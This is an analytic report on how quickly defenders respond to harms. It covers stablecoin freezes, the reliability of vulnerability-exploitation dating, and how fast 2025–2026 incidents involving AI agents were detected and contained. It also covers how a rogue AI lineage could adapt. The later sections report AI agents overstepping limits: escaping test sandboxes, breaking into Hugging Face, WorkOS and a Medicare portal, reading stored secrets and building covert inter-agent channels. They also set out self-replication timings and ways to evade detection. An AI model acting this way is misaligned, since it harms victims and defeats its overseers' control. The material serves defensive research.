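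Circle froze $800 million within 73 minutes in the Binance theft, but it is unclear whether it had received a legal order or a police request. If it had, the legal route can be fast enough to stop a theft in progress, at least when the FBI is already involved. Otherwise, Circle departed from the rule it had defended in April.

Circle acknowledges that the law is too slow. It wants legislators to create safe harbours that protect issuers from liability when they act quickly against theft. A safe harbour could allow a short freeze that lapses unless a court confirms it. Such a rule would have covered the hours that mattered in the Drift case, and an innocent owner would have lost access for only a few days.

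### What the GENIUS Act requires

U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), the main US law on stablecoins, passed in July 2025. It defines a "lawful order" as a final and valid requirement under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, to seize, freeze, burn or block the transfer of stablecoins. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. Exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the US unless the issuer is technically able to comply with such orders and does so. This rule affects Tether, which is based in El Salvador.

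A Senate Banking Committee fact sheet, written before the bill passed, adds that issuers must have policies for blocking and freezing transactions that break federal or state law. Issuers must also certify that they have measures against money laundering and sanctions violations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The definition of a lawful order sets no deadline in hours. It also requires orders to be specific, so investigators have to trace the money to particular accounts before anyone can issue one, and in the Drift theft the money kept moving for hours.

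Regulators' proposals of February and April 2026 left open whether an issuer must freeze money during a theft. The main provisions will take effect when the final rules are ready, or on 18 January 2027 if they are not ready by then, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

Existing rules require businesses like Circle to telephone law enforcement immediately about ongoing money laundering. The lawsuit over Drift may also settle whether that duty extends to freezing the money, which the plaintiff, Joshua McCollum, wants a federal court in Massachusetts to decide.

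## How far can the published figures be trusted?

The published figures are good enough for rough comparisons, but many rely on the date an event was recorded, sometimes years after it happened. In November 2026 the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) checked the dates used to measure how long attackers use a flaw before a patch exists. It had evidence of attacks on 3,758 flaws, but could show that attackers had used 59 of them before a patch existed.

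### How CIRCL dated the flaws

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) used only public records that software can read, including CVE records (CVE gives each publicly known flaw a number), software makers' advisories, and several catalogues of exploited flaws, such as CISA's. For each flaw, they looked for seven events and dated each one they found by its earliest evidence. Evidence normally appears after the event, so the earliest date is the closest available to when the event happened.

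The study used a record only if it stated which flaw it described, because databases also link records of different but related flaws. It treated a date without a time as covering the whole day, so if the first attack and the patch are both dated 5 May, the gap could be anything from minus one day to plus one day, and the dates don't show which came first.

| Event | Flaws with a date | Share |
|---|---|---|
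| First evidence of attacks | 3,756 | 99.9% |
| Public disclosure | 3,688 | 98.1% |
| Publication of exploit code | 1,367 | 36.4% |
| Patch | 590 | 15.7% |
| Discovery | 362 | 9.6% |
| Report to the software's maker | 0 | 0% |
| Maker's acknowledgement | 0 | 0% |

Two security researchers proposed in 2015 that the industry record when a maker hears of a flaw and when it replies. In 2026, neither date was available for any of these flaws, so these records cannot show how quickly makers respond.

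A flaw with no patch date may still have a patch. For 1,503 of the 3,168 flaws without a dated patch, the records list software versions that may contain a fix, but the CVE format has no field for a version's release date. Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 532 of the 590 patch dates, so any result mostly reflects those two companies' practices.

Almost every flaw had an attack date, but most of these dates were poor evidence of when attacks began. For 2,401 flaws, the date was the day someone added the flaw to a catalogue. Decoy machines and sinkholes recorded attacks directly for only 875 flaws, and they can't record attacks made before their operators began watching. Another 343 dates came from Telegram posts that a language model classified, and nobody has measured the model's accuracy.

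Publishers also add flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on 3 November 2021, the day it opened the KEV catalogue. In all, 1,041 of the attack dates fall on days when someone listed or imported a backlog, and attacks on those flaws had begun earlier, often by years.

### What the 59 cases measure

Only 590 flaws had both an attack date and a patch date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside 135 whose attack date fell on a bulk day and 89 for which they could not establish whether the patch or the evidence of attacks came first. The patch came before the evidence of attacks in 307 of the remaining 366, by a median of 188 days, and after it in the other 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

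Attackers may beat the patch more than 16% of the time, because the figure depends on when attacks were first recorded. If attackers used a flaw a month before its patch in 2022, but the earliest record of the attack is a catalogue entry from 2023, the flaw is counted as patched first.

The 7.6-day figure is hardly more reliable. In 50 of the 59 cases the gap starts at a catalogue listing, and in 42 it ends with a fix from Red Hat, which distributes other developers' software and may issue a fix months after they do. The true exposure could be longer if the listing came late, or shorter if the developers released their fix before Red Hat did.

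An earlier run, on 28 October, took 2,225 of its 5,620 attack dates (40%) from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. The program that collected those entries had stored each one as an attack, although publishing exploit code is different from using it. After this error was corrected, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86, and the median gap between attack and patch fell from 39.5 to 10.6 days.

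The researchers then found more errors. One catalogue had used each flaw's publication time as the listing date for 11% of its entries. Accepting those dates would have raised the number of flaws attacked before disclosure from 69 to 157. A maker had also added a 2026 flaw to a 2024 advisory, so the wait for a patch came out as 744 days instead of 21.

The researchers found these errors because they had kept the source of every date. Checking the calculations would not have revealed them, since none were mistakes of arithmetic. The paper was a conference submission when it appeared, and it covers one database on one day, but the researchers have published their code and the results for each flaw. Most of the companies and agencies that publish response times release only totals, so outsiders cannot find similar errors in their figures.

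### Is time to exploit really falling to zero?

The best-known trend in this field depends on the same kinds of date. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* explains how the website calculates time to exploit for flaws that attackers are known to have used. The table gives some of its results, grouped by the year in each flaw's CVE number. The mean leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of values, except in the years with the smallest samples.

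| Year | Flaws | Median days | Mean days | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

The figures for the early years are too high. As *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) explains, CISA's catalogue opened only in 2021 and the EU's in 2024, so nobody could add an older flaw to either until years after its disclosure. A flaw from July 2018 that CISA listed on the catalogue's first day would show a gap of more than 1,200 days, even if attackers had used it within a week. For flaws published before 2022, Zero Day Clock reduces this problem by using the date when exploit code appeared where there is no earlier listing, a substitution that CIRCL had to undo.

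The figures for the latest years are probably too low, for a different reason. Zero Day Clock last audited its table on 11 May 2026. By that date, a flaw published on 1 April could have a gap of at most 40 days, while a flaw from 2018 could have a gap of eight years. A 2026 flaw that attackers first use in 2027 will be added to the 2026 row and raise its averages. The trend is therefore exaggerated at both ends.

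Disclosure dates can also mislead. Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock*, a critical blog post, that CVE does not record when a flaw first became public. One flaw in the mail program Sendmail has a 1999 CVE number but became public in 1983. If someone describes a flaw online in March, attackers use it in April and CVE publishes the record in May, the CVE date makes the attack seem to have come before disclosure.

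Jericho counts 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, whereas Zero Day Clock had 320. Zero Day Clock also includes flaws exploited on the day of disclosure, which may explain some of the difference. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with Zero Day Clock's sources, and has not seen Zero Day Clock's raw data.

One of the website's rules has the opposite effect. It discards any flaw that attackers seem to have used more than 180 days before disclosure, on the grounds that such gaps usually come from CVE numbers issued late. The rule would exclude the Windows kernel flaw that attackers were using 182 days before disclosure, as well as many older cases. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study of 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

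*Certifying Ghosts* repeated the analysis with the EU's database, leaving out the early years, which bulk listings had distorted. It still found that when attackers use a flaw at all, they begin within days. Leaving out those years doesn't correct the latest ones, however, and the paper's argument that EU product certification is too slow depends on attacks starting quickly. Mandiant's own tracking also shows a large fall in the time attackers take to start, so attacks probably are starting sooner. The size of the fall is much less certain, and Jericho rightly doubts a forecast that the average will be one minute by 2028.

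### Errors that make defenders look faster

Counting only finished cases makes patching look faster than it is. The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, showed this with a sample of 1,000 scanner records, 250 of which were still open. The closed records had a mean fix time of 70 days and a median of 20. Treating each open record as if the owner had fixed the flaw on the last day of observation raised the mean to 108 days and the median to 24, which is still too low. Cyentia could not calculate the true mean because the longest-running case was still open.

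Researchers can make the same mistake by setting a time limit. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) found that software projects took a median of 34 days to fix a flaw, but it included only fixes made within a year, which removed more than a third of its records. It also missed fixes that developers had made without mentioning the flaw's CVE number, and those could have been faster or slower.

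Samples made up of a vendor's customers usually make patching look faster than it is, because organisations that pay for a scanner probably patch sooner than those that don't. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* confirms that Tenable, as well as Qualys, contributed to Verizon's patching data. A vendor's customers also change from year to year. In Qualys' records, organisations repaired 22.5% of instances before CISA's listing in the first cycle and 6.3% in the second. Qualys attributes part of the drop to the larger share of well-run organisations in its early sample.

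Qualys also removes records marked as "ignored". Some of these are probably false alarms, but others may be real flaws that somebody decided not to fix.

Measurements that start when a site is blocklisted also understate the delay, because they leave out the time before it was detected. This is partly why the figures for removing phishing sites range from hours to months. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that malicious phishing domains went undetected for a median of 16.3 days, apparently counting from registration. Hijacked domains took a median of 86 days to detect.

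Some harm is missing from the figures because nobody reports it. According to CircleID's post on the reporting gap, a victim who can't find a registrar's complaint form never files a complaint that could be counted. Industry estimates of 24 to 72 hours for a cooperative registrar leave out such cases, which are likely to last longest. The figures would also leave out a rogue AI lineage that paid its server bills and attacked nobody, because there would be no victim to report it.

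Police mostly publicise the takedowns they complete, and there appears to be no count of those they abandoned. Before August 2026, a list of completed takedowns would have left out Sality, although investigators had been working on it for about nine years. Today's lists leave out the botnets that investigators are still working on, some of which may be older than any that police have dismantled.

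Publicity can also make takedowns look less durable than they are, because botnets that return usually get more news coverage than those that stay down. The Cambridge study of booters avoided this bias by following every seized site, including the 23 that never came back.

### Errors that make defenders look slower

A few very long cases raise the mean and make the typical defender look slow. Extreme cases can also distort the mean time to exploit, and may partly explain why Mandiant's is negative. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, in which the code appeared after a median of two days and a mean of 91. They suggest reporting positive and negative gaps separately, since a mean over both describes neither group.

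Raw counts of abuse make large hosting companies look careless. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017) modelled phishing sites at 45,358 hosting providers and found that structural factors alone explained 84% of the variation in the number of sites. Among 105 otherwise similar providers, prices, the popularity of the hosted websites and the use of common website software explained 77% of the remaining variation, which left little for differences in effort to explain. Spamhaus' command server rankings probably have the same weakness, although rented command servers may not follow the same pattern as phishing sites on hacked web pages.

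Companies that sell a remedy benefit from figures that show slow or worsening responses. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* says it "takes around 5 months" for an average organisation to fix half of its flaws, gives advice for 2026 and ends with an offer to measure the reader's own performance. The claim is based on a figure of 159 days from Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019), so the data are at least seven years old. That report also gives 90 days for a group of 12 example firms, so the result depends heavily on which firms are included.

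Empirical Security also quotes a mean of 183 days. Cyentia itself later explained that nobody can calculate a mean if the longest-running case is still open, so this figure probably rests on an unstated assumption.

A figure from a source with a commercial interest can still be correct, and the interest may affect only the conclusion drawn from it. For example, Abbasi, who leads Qualys' threat research, argues that only automated repair can keep up with the volume of flaws.

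### What nobody publishes

The dates and counts in this table do not appear to be public for any large set of cases.

| Countermeasure | Missing information | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | When the maker learned of the flaw, when attacks began and when the original developers released a fix | Disclosure and catalogue dates |
| Disconnecting a rented server | Time from report to disconnection at the largest cloud companies | Counts of live command servers |
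| Suspending a domain | When harm began, and when the registrar received each report | Time since blocklisting |
| Quarantining a leaked key | The range of delays across all leaks | A few experiments |
| Botnet takedown | When preparation began, which operations failed and when the botnet regained its former size | Police announcements |
| Freezing cryptocurrency | When the issuer first received a warning | The time of the freeze on the blockchain |

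Some of the missing dates exist but aren't freely available. Jericho says the security company Flashpoint, which owns VulnDB, tracks eight dates for each flaw, including its actual disclosure and first known exploitation. CISA must also know the date of the first attack for some KEV entries, and Jericho sees no reason to withhold those dates. An exact date could sometimes identify a victim or an informant, but CISA could publish the month instead.

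### What a good dataset would record

A useful record would follow one case through the whole countermeasure cycle, giving the dates when the harm began, when it was detected and reported, when a decision was made and when the action took effect. For the rented server that began its attacks on 1 March, it would show the eleven-day cycle as well as the host's one-day response. If nobody knew when the harm began, the record would give the date of the earliest evidence and label it that way.

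The record would give the source and precision of each date. It would also define what counts as one case, since Qualys' 9-day median and Verizon's 43-day median seem to differ because one counts machines and the other counts organisations. It would give the reason each case ended, since a server may disappear because the host disconnected it or because the customer left.

A better measure of patching speed would include flaws that haven't been fixed yet. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) does this for Linux, the operating system on most servers. It measures from the code change that introduced each flaw to the first fix in each supported version, and treats flaws without a fix as censored cases. The start dates are approximate, but measuring from them includes the years before anyone noticed the flaw.

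Publishers could supply much of the missing data with little extra work. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy ask catalogues to give the date of the first observed attack separately from the listing date, and developers to publish the dates of their fixes. A draft extension to the format for flaw records already has fields for when a flaw was reported, acknowledged, fixed and first attacked. Larger hosting companies could separate malware from other illegal content in the median response times they already publish under the EU's Digital Services Act.

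## How quickly were AI agents noticed and stopped in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face cut them off about two and a half days after they first extracted data from its servers. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice what the agents were doing and began stopping them within six hours of noticing. In several other incidents of 2025 and 2026, weeks or months passed before the victim or the public heard anything.

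An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using online services itself. None of these incidents is known to have involved a rogue AI lineage. In every case, people had started the agents, usually to test them, and could switch them off. The incidents are still the closest real evidence of how quickly defenders notice and stop AI systems that act against their operators' intentions.

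### The dates

In the table, attribution means establishing whose agents were responsible. Dates are in 2026 unless stated, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Start | Detection | Containment | Attribution | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run with Anthropic's AI | – | Mid-September 2025 | Over about ten days | – | During those ten days | November 2025 |
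| Anthropic models in evaluations | April | – | – | – | – | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini models | May | – | – | – | – | Confirmed in September |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | – | August | 10 September | – |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | About 13 July by Hugging Face, 19 July by OpenAI | 13 July at Hugging Face, from 19 July at OpenAI | 20 July | Hugging Face found out itself | 16 July, with the source on 21 July |
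| Agents at Epoch AI | 20 October | – | – | – | – | By 16 November |
| Researcher's agent at WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | 30 October | By 6 November | WorkOS found out itself | 2 November, with the source on 6 November |

The next table gives the intervals. The Hugging Face incident has two rows because Hugging Face and OpenAI each had their own countermeasure cycle. OpenAI's cycle starts on 8 July, when its agents regained internet access after an earlier repair.

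| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to containment | Start to public disclosure | Slowest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | – | Up to about 10 days | – | Disclosure, about two months after detection |
| Anthropic evaluations | – | – | 91–120 days | – |
| Gemini | – | – | 93–152 days | – |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | – | – | Detection |
| Hugging Face, the victim | Under 2.5 days | Probably under a day | 5 days | Attribution, 7 days after containment |
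| Hugging Face, OpenAI's side | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours to the first shutdowns | 13 days | Detection |
| Epoch AI | – | – | Up to 27 days | – |
| WorkOS | 5 days | Same day | 8 days | Detection, or attribution at up to 7 days |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and they went looking online for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised program to administrator-level access on several groups of servers. Hugging Face would have had to act that Saturday night to prevent this.

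The agents' last recorded action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access. It was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first data left, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a longer period, starting on 9 July and covering about 17,600 actions, because Hugging Face also counted the agents' preparations on other companies' machines.

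It is less certain when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", most likely Monday. The company's AI-assisted alerts found the intrusion by connecting several signals. But noze reports that several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack and that nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed detection.

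Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse the attack log, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It had cut them off, but they were still running at OpenAI, and on 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began shutting down the test at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a server. They also solved one of the test's tasks three minutes before the shutdown began.

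Finding every running copy took longer than stopping the attack. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI owned the model and controlled the computers, so it should have been easy to list where the model was running, but defenders pursuing a rogue AI lineage would have no such list.

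OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases almost by accident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in its agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

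### Warnings that led to no action

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents through a service that supplied software packages. On 26 June agents took administrator control of that service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents continued until they overloaded the service on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day.

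In this case, detection took about a day and the decision took eight days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The weekend timing probably made things worse. 27 June, 4 July and 11 July were Saturdays, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. Agents work at the same pace all week, but security teams are usually smaller at weekends.

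The early July repair also shows how quickly agents recovered from a fix. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the outside internet 47 hours after the service came online, at 00:06 on 8 July, and had a new message channel within 63 hours, by 16:01 that day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

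The tests may have been off for most of the 47 hours. After they restarted, the agents needed at most about a day to get online and between 16 and 40 hours to set up the channel. This is the closest any of these incidents comes to a measured adaptation cycle, but it is imperfect because the agents that got back online were probably new ones with fresh tasks, which had not lost anything. OpenAI had also trained the agents' model while the earlier channel existed, so deleting the old messages removed the channel but not whatever the model had learned from using it.

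### Incidents that took months to surface

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. The government was unaware for 84 days, but the agent may well have finished with the files on the first day.

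A victim who hasn't noticed an incident depends on the developer to report it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a report on another incident, said in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that the AI company should have reported that incident "immediately".

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations, with the first break-in in April. A malicious software package that one model had published ran on 15 systems. Google's Gemini models carried out intrusions in May that were not confirmed until September. These gaps of three to five months are a long time for a victim not to know, but the available dates don't show whether the companies were slow to notice or slow to disclose.

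Many of these incidents may have a common cause. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed isolation controls that staff had not set up as intended. CyberScoop reports that in one such test, on 29 July, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that they mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test built around an invented company. The firm only recently discovered that the invented company's name matched a real domain.

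Lahav said that Irregular solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He may mean the day Irregular found the fault. If the same fault lay behind Anthropic's incidents, the first breach was months earlier, and the same-day figure leaves out most of the time between that breach and the fix.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, has had similar problems. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents in one of the institute's own evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to see what they are capable of.

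The espionage campaign of 2025 was different because people directed it, choosing the targets and using Anthropic's model Claude to do most of the hacking. Anthropic said it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying victims. It could do this because the attackers were using its servers, and it would have had no accounts to ban if they had run a model on their own machines.

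### Cases since October 2026

WorkOS, which supplies tools to software developers, confirmed unauthorised access to an internal sales tool starting on 25 October. On 30 October staff noticed an unusual number of requests for customer records and contained the access the same day by closing the tool to the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The bulk download of customer records had already finished by then, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026).

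A security researcher then told WorkOS that the intruder was an agent he had been testing, which had left its isolated environment by accident. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm checked and confirmed his evidence. The agent ran on ARTEX, a security testing framework. Bot Mutiny has also covered deliberate attacks with ARTEX, by a China-linked group and against South Korean banks, so WorkOS could not have told from the tool alone that the intrusion was an accident.

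The other well-dated case involves Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test for AI models. The company Trajectory Labs had told agents to obtain official answers to questions that did not exist, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing Epoch's live website. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a blog post based on press coverage, says that Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours Epoch counted 36,411 requests to a test address and 487 messages.

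Unlike most victims, Epoch evidently noticed the agents while they were still active, though the post gives no detection time. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website without shutting the agents down, so some were able to return to the real site.

The fastest reported attack is also the least certain. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that AI agents had broken into a client's systems, stolen data and encrypted everything within 14 minutes. He said staff noticed about four and a half hours later, when systems began to fail. Nobody has verified his account, and he did not name the company, as Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* points out. If it is accurate, detection took about 19 times as long as the attack, and only an automatic response could have interrupted it.

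### What gave the agents away

Several incidents were noticed after activity rose suddenly or a system broke down. OpenAI properly investigated its package service only after the agents, which had controlled it for eight days, overloaded it. WorkOS missed five days of access but noticed the bulk download. Kennedy's client noticed an outage. Quieter activity also triggered alerts at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but people set them aside or failed to connect them.

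Agents that make thousands of requests in pursuit of a test answer are easy to notice. A rogue AI lineage trying to keep its servers would have reason to keep its activity low, and one that did would probably take longer to detect than the agents in these incidents.

Attribution depended on the operator each time. OpenAI recognised its own agents' files, and the WorkOS researcher came forward. Epoch relied on Trajectory Labs for the name of the model, Gemini 4 Argon, and could not confirm it independently. Hugging Face and WorkOS closed their own systems without knowing who was responsible, but this protected only those two companies. The agents at OpenAI kept running for six more days, until OpenAI noticed. A rogue AI lineage without an operator would have nobody to come forward, so defenders would have to trace it from the servers and accounts it used.

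### Do these cases flatter defenders?

These incidents make defenders look faster than they would be against a lineage, mainly because the developer could switch off its own agents. OpenAI could do this without an abuse report, a court order or help from a hosting company, and it had logs of what the agents had done. The agents left control scripts on Hugging Face's machines, but the models ran at OpenAI, so stopping the tests stopped the agents everywhere. If a lineage had copies on rented servers in several countries, defenders would have to repeat the work at every provider.

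The list also leaves out incidents nobody has found yet, so it is biased towards short delays. The Medicare case could easily have stayed unknown, since the victim had apparently not noticed it.

Other features make defenders look slower than they could be. Testers believed their agents were isolated, so nobody was watching for break-ins elsewhere. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not test that claim, because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. An earlier alert might not have helped, since staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the test continue.

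The date of the public announcement can make a response look slower than it was, as with cryptocurrency freezes. Anthropic took about two months to publish its report on the espionage campaign but only about ten days to ban the accounts.

Defenders can also shorten some of these delays with little effort, because several came from decisions rather than technical limits. OpenAI is building a mechanism that would end a test automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. This would have helped when nobody answered an alert, but not on 27 June, when someone answered and decided to carry on.

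## How quickly could a rogue AI lineage adapt?

Nobody appears to have timed a full adaptation cycle, in which a lineage loses a server or an account, changes something and gets running again. Experiments published in 2026 timed parts of it. An AI agent can copy itself to a new machine in under an hour if the machine is easy to break into, and improving a model by further training takes between ten hours and several days. Almost nobody has measured how long an agent would need to work out what stopped it and find a change that helps.

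A lineage could respond to a countermeasure by moving to another machine or provider, rewriting its model's instructions and tools, or switching to a different openly available model. It could also fine-tune its model, which means training it further on selected examples, or train a new one, but these options are slower.

### Moving to another machine

The shortest copying time, an average of about 54 minutes per copy, comes from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Palisade rented four machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India and started one agent on the first, using Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total.

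Palisade built the targets to be easy. Each had no defences and one planted flaw, and the agent knew where to find the flaw. Each also had a graphics processor (GPU) large enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Even so, in separate runs against a single target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in only 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 of 47. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but it was installing a Qwen model, because it has no access to its own files.

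The 54-minute figure therefore understates how long a typical copy takes, just as averaging only completed repairs makes patching look faster than it is. If a third of attempts succeed, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each copy takes three attempts on average, or about 2.7 hours.

In a University of Toronto test reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a self-copying program into an isolated network of 33 machines. The program ran on an openly available model from 2025. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it reached an average of 20.4 machines and 5.1 generations, with each copy counted as one generation after the copy that made it. That is about 33 hours a generation, including time lost to failures, or somewhat less if the last generation began well before the week ended. The program took about five days to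 reach half of the network.

The program was slower than Palisade's agent partly because it had to examine unfamiliar machines, each of which took hundreds of requests to the model. The number of machines it controlled also grew at a steady rate at first, whereas it would have grown exponentially if every copy had made new copies at the same rate. One likely reason is that the copies shared a fixed amount of computing power. The researchers ran the model on their own 30 GPUs, which allowed each experiment about ten requests at a time, however many copies it had.

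Guan and colleagues warn that this arrangement may have made the spread look faster than it would be for a program starting from a single GPU. In a separate test, they checked whether a copy could set up its own model on a machine the agent already had full access to. Copies did this in 22 of 32 attempts. When copies could rely on a model running elsewhere, 30 of 32 started successfully.

Neither experiment timed a move to a new provider. Palisade had rented its machines in advance, and the Toronto network was fixed. A lineage that lost its hosting account would have to find another company and a way to pay, or find a vulnerable machine with a suitable GPU. Palisade thinks finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory. Human operators of DDoS-for-hire sites took a median of 19 hours to return after the 2022 seizures, but many had probably done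 it before.

### Changing the instructions, the tools or the model

A lineage's quickest response ought to be changing its models' written instructions or the software that lets them run commands, because neither change requires training. Guan and colleagues saw agents rewrite their own code on several occasions after a failed attempt, and they kept all safety controls outside the machines the agents could reach. There appears to be no published measurement of how long such rewrites take or how often they help.

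Models can also use new information that reaches them as text. Three of the Toronto machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The researchers gave the program published descriptions of these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines (61%), compared with 44% across the network. Patching only the flaws that a model learned about in training would therefore not be enough to stop it. The researchers' claim that the program could use a new flaw within hours of disclosure is plausible, but they did not time it.

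Switching to another model means downloading and installing it. Palisade's copies also had to transfer and install a model, so an hour or less is a reasonable guess for a model of similar size. The benefit can be large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* compares two Qwen models of the same size, an older one and its successor. The older model broke into the target in 36% of its 25 runs and never produced a working copy, while the newer one broke in 81% of the time over 31 runs and produced a working copy in 13% of them. With so few runs, the difference in copies could be chance, but the difference in break-ins is too large for that.

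A replacement model might not continue what the old one had started. In Palisade's runs, refusal rates against the first target ranged from zero for some models to 62% for the largest Qwen model. A lineage could test a replacement before relying on it, which would delay the switch, or keep the old model running alongside it.

### Fine-tuning and training

AI agents can already fine-tune small models within a day, with mixed results. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to improve a small model at a single skill, such as mathematics or coding. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% on the tests, up from 7.5% before training, while versions tuned by the models' developers averaged 51.1%.

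The untrained models reached 18.1% when given a few worked examples before each question, so changing the instructions produced most of the gain that ten hours of training did. Training helped more with some narrow skills. One agent's model scored 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for the developer's own version.

Some agents broke the rules of the test by downloading a version that a developer had already tuned instead of tuning the model themselves. A rogue AI lineage would not have to follow those rules, so it would have reason to fine-tune a model only if no published one did what it needed.

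Agents can do better on the same task with better instructions. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's score on the ten-hour task from 12.1 to 19.6 by giving it a structured workflow.

More time and hardware make a larger difference. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a team of four agents, each with eight GPUs, spend 104 hours turning an untuned model with 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) into a general assistant. On tests the agents did not know about, the model's score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, level with the 47.9 of the developer's own version. The work cost about $12,000.

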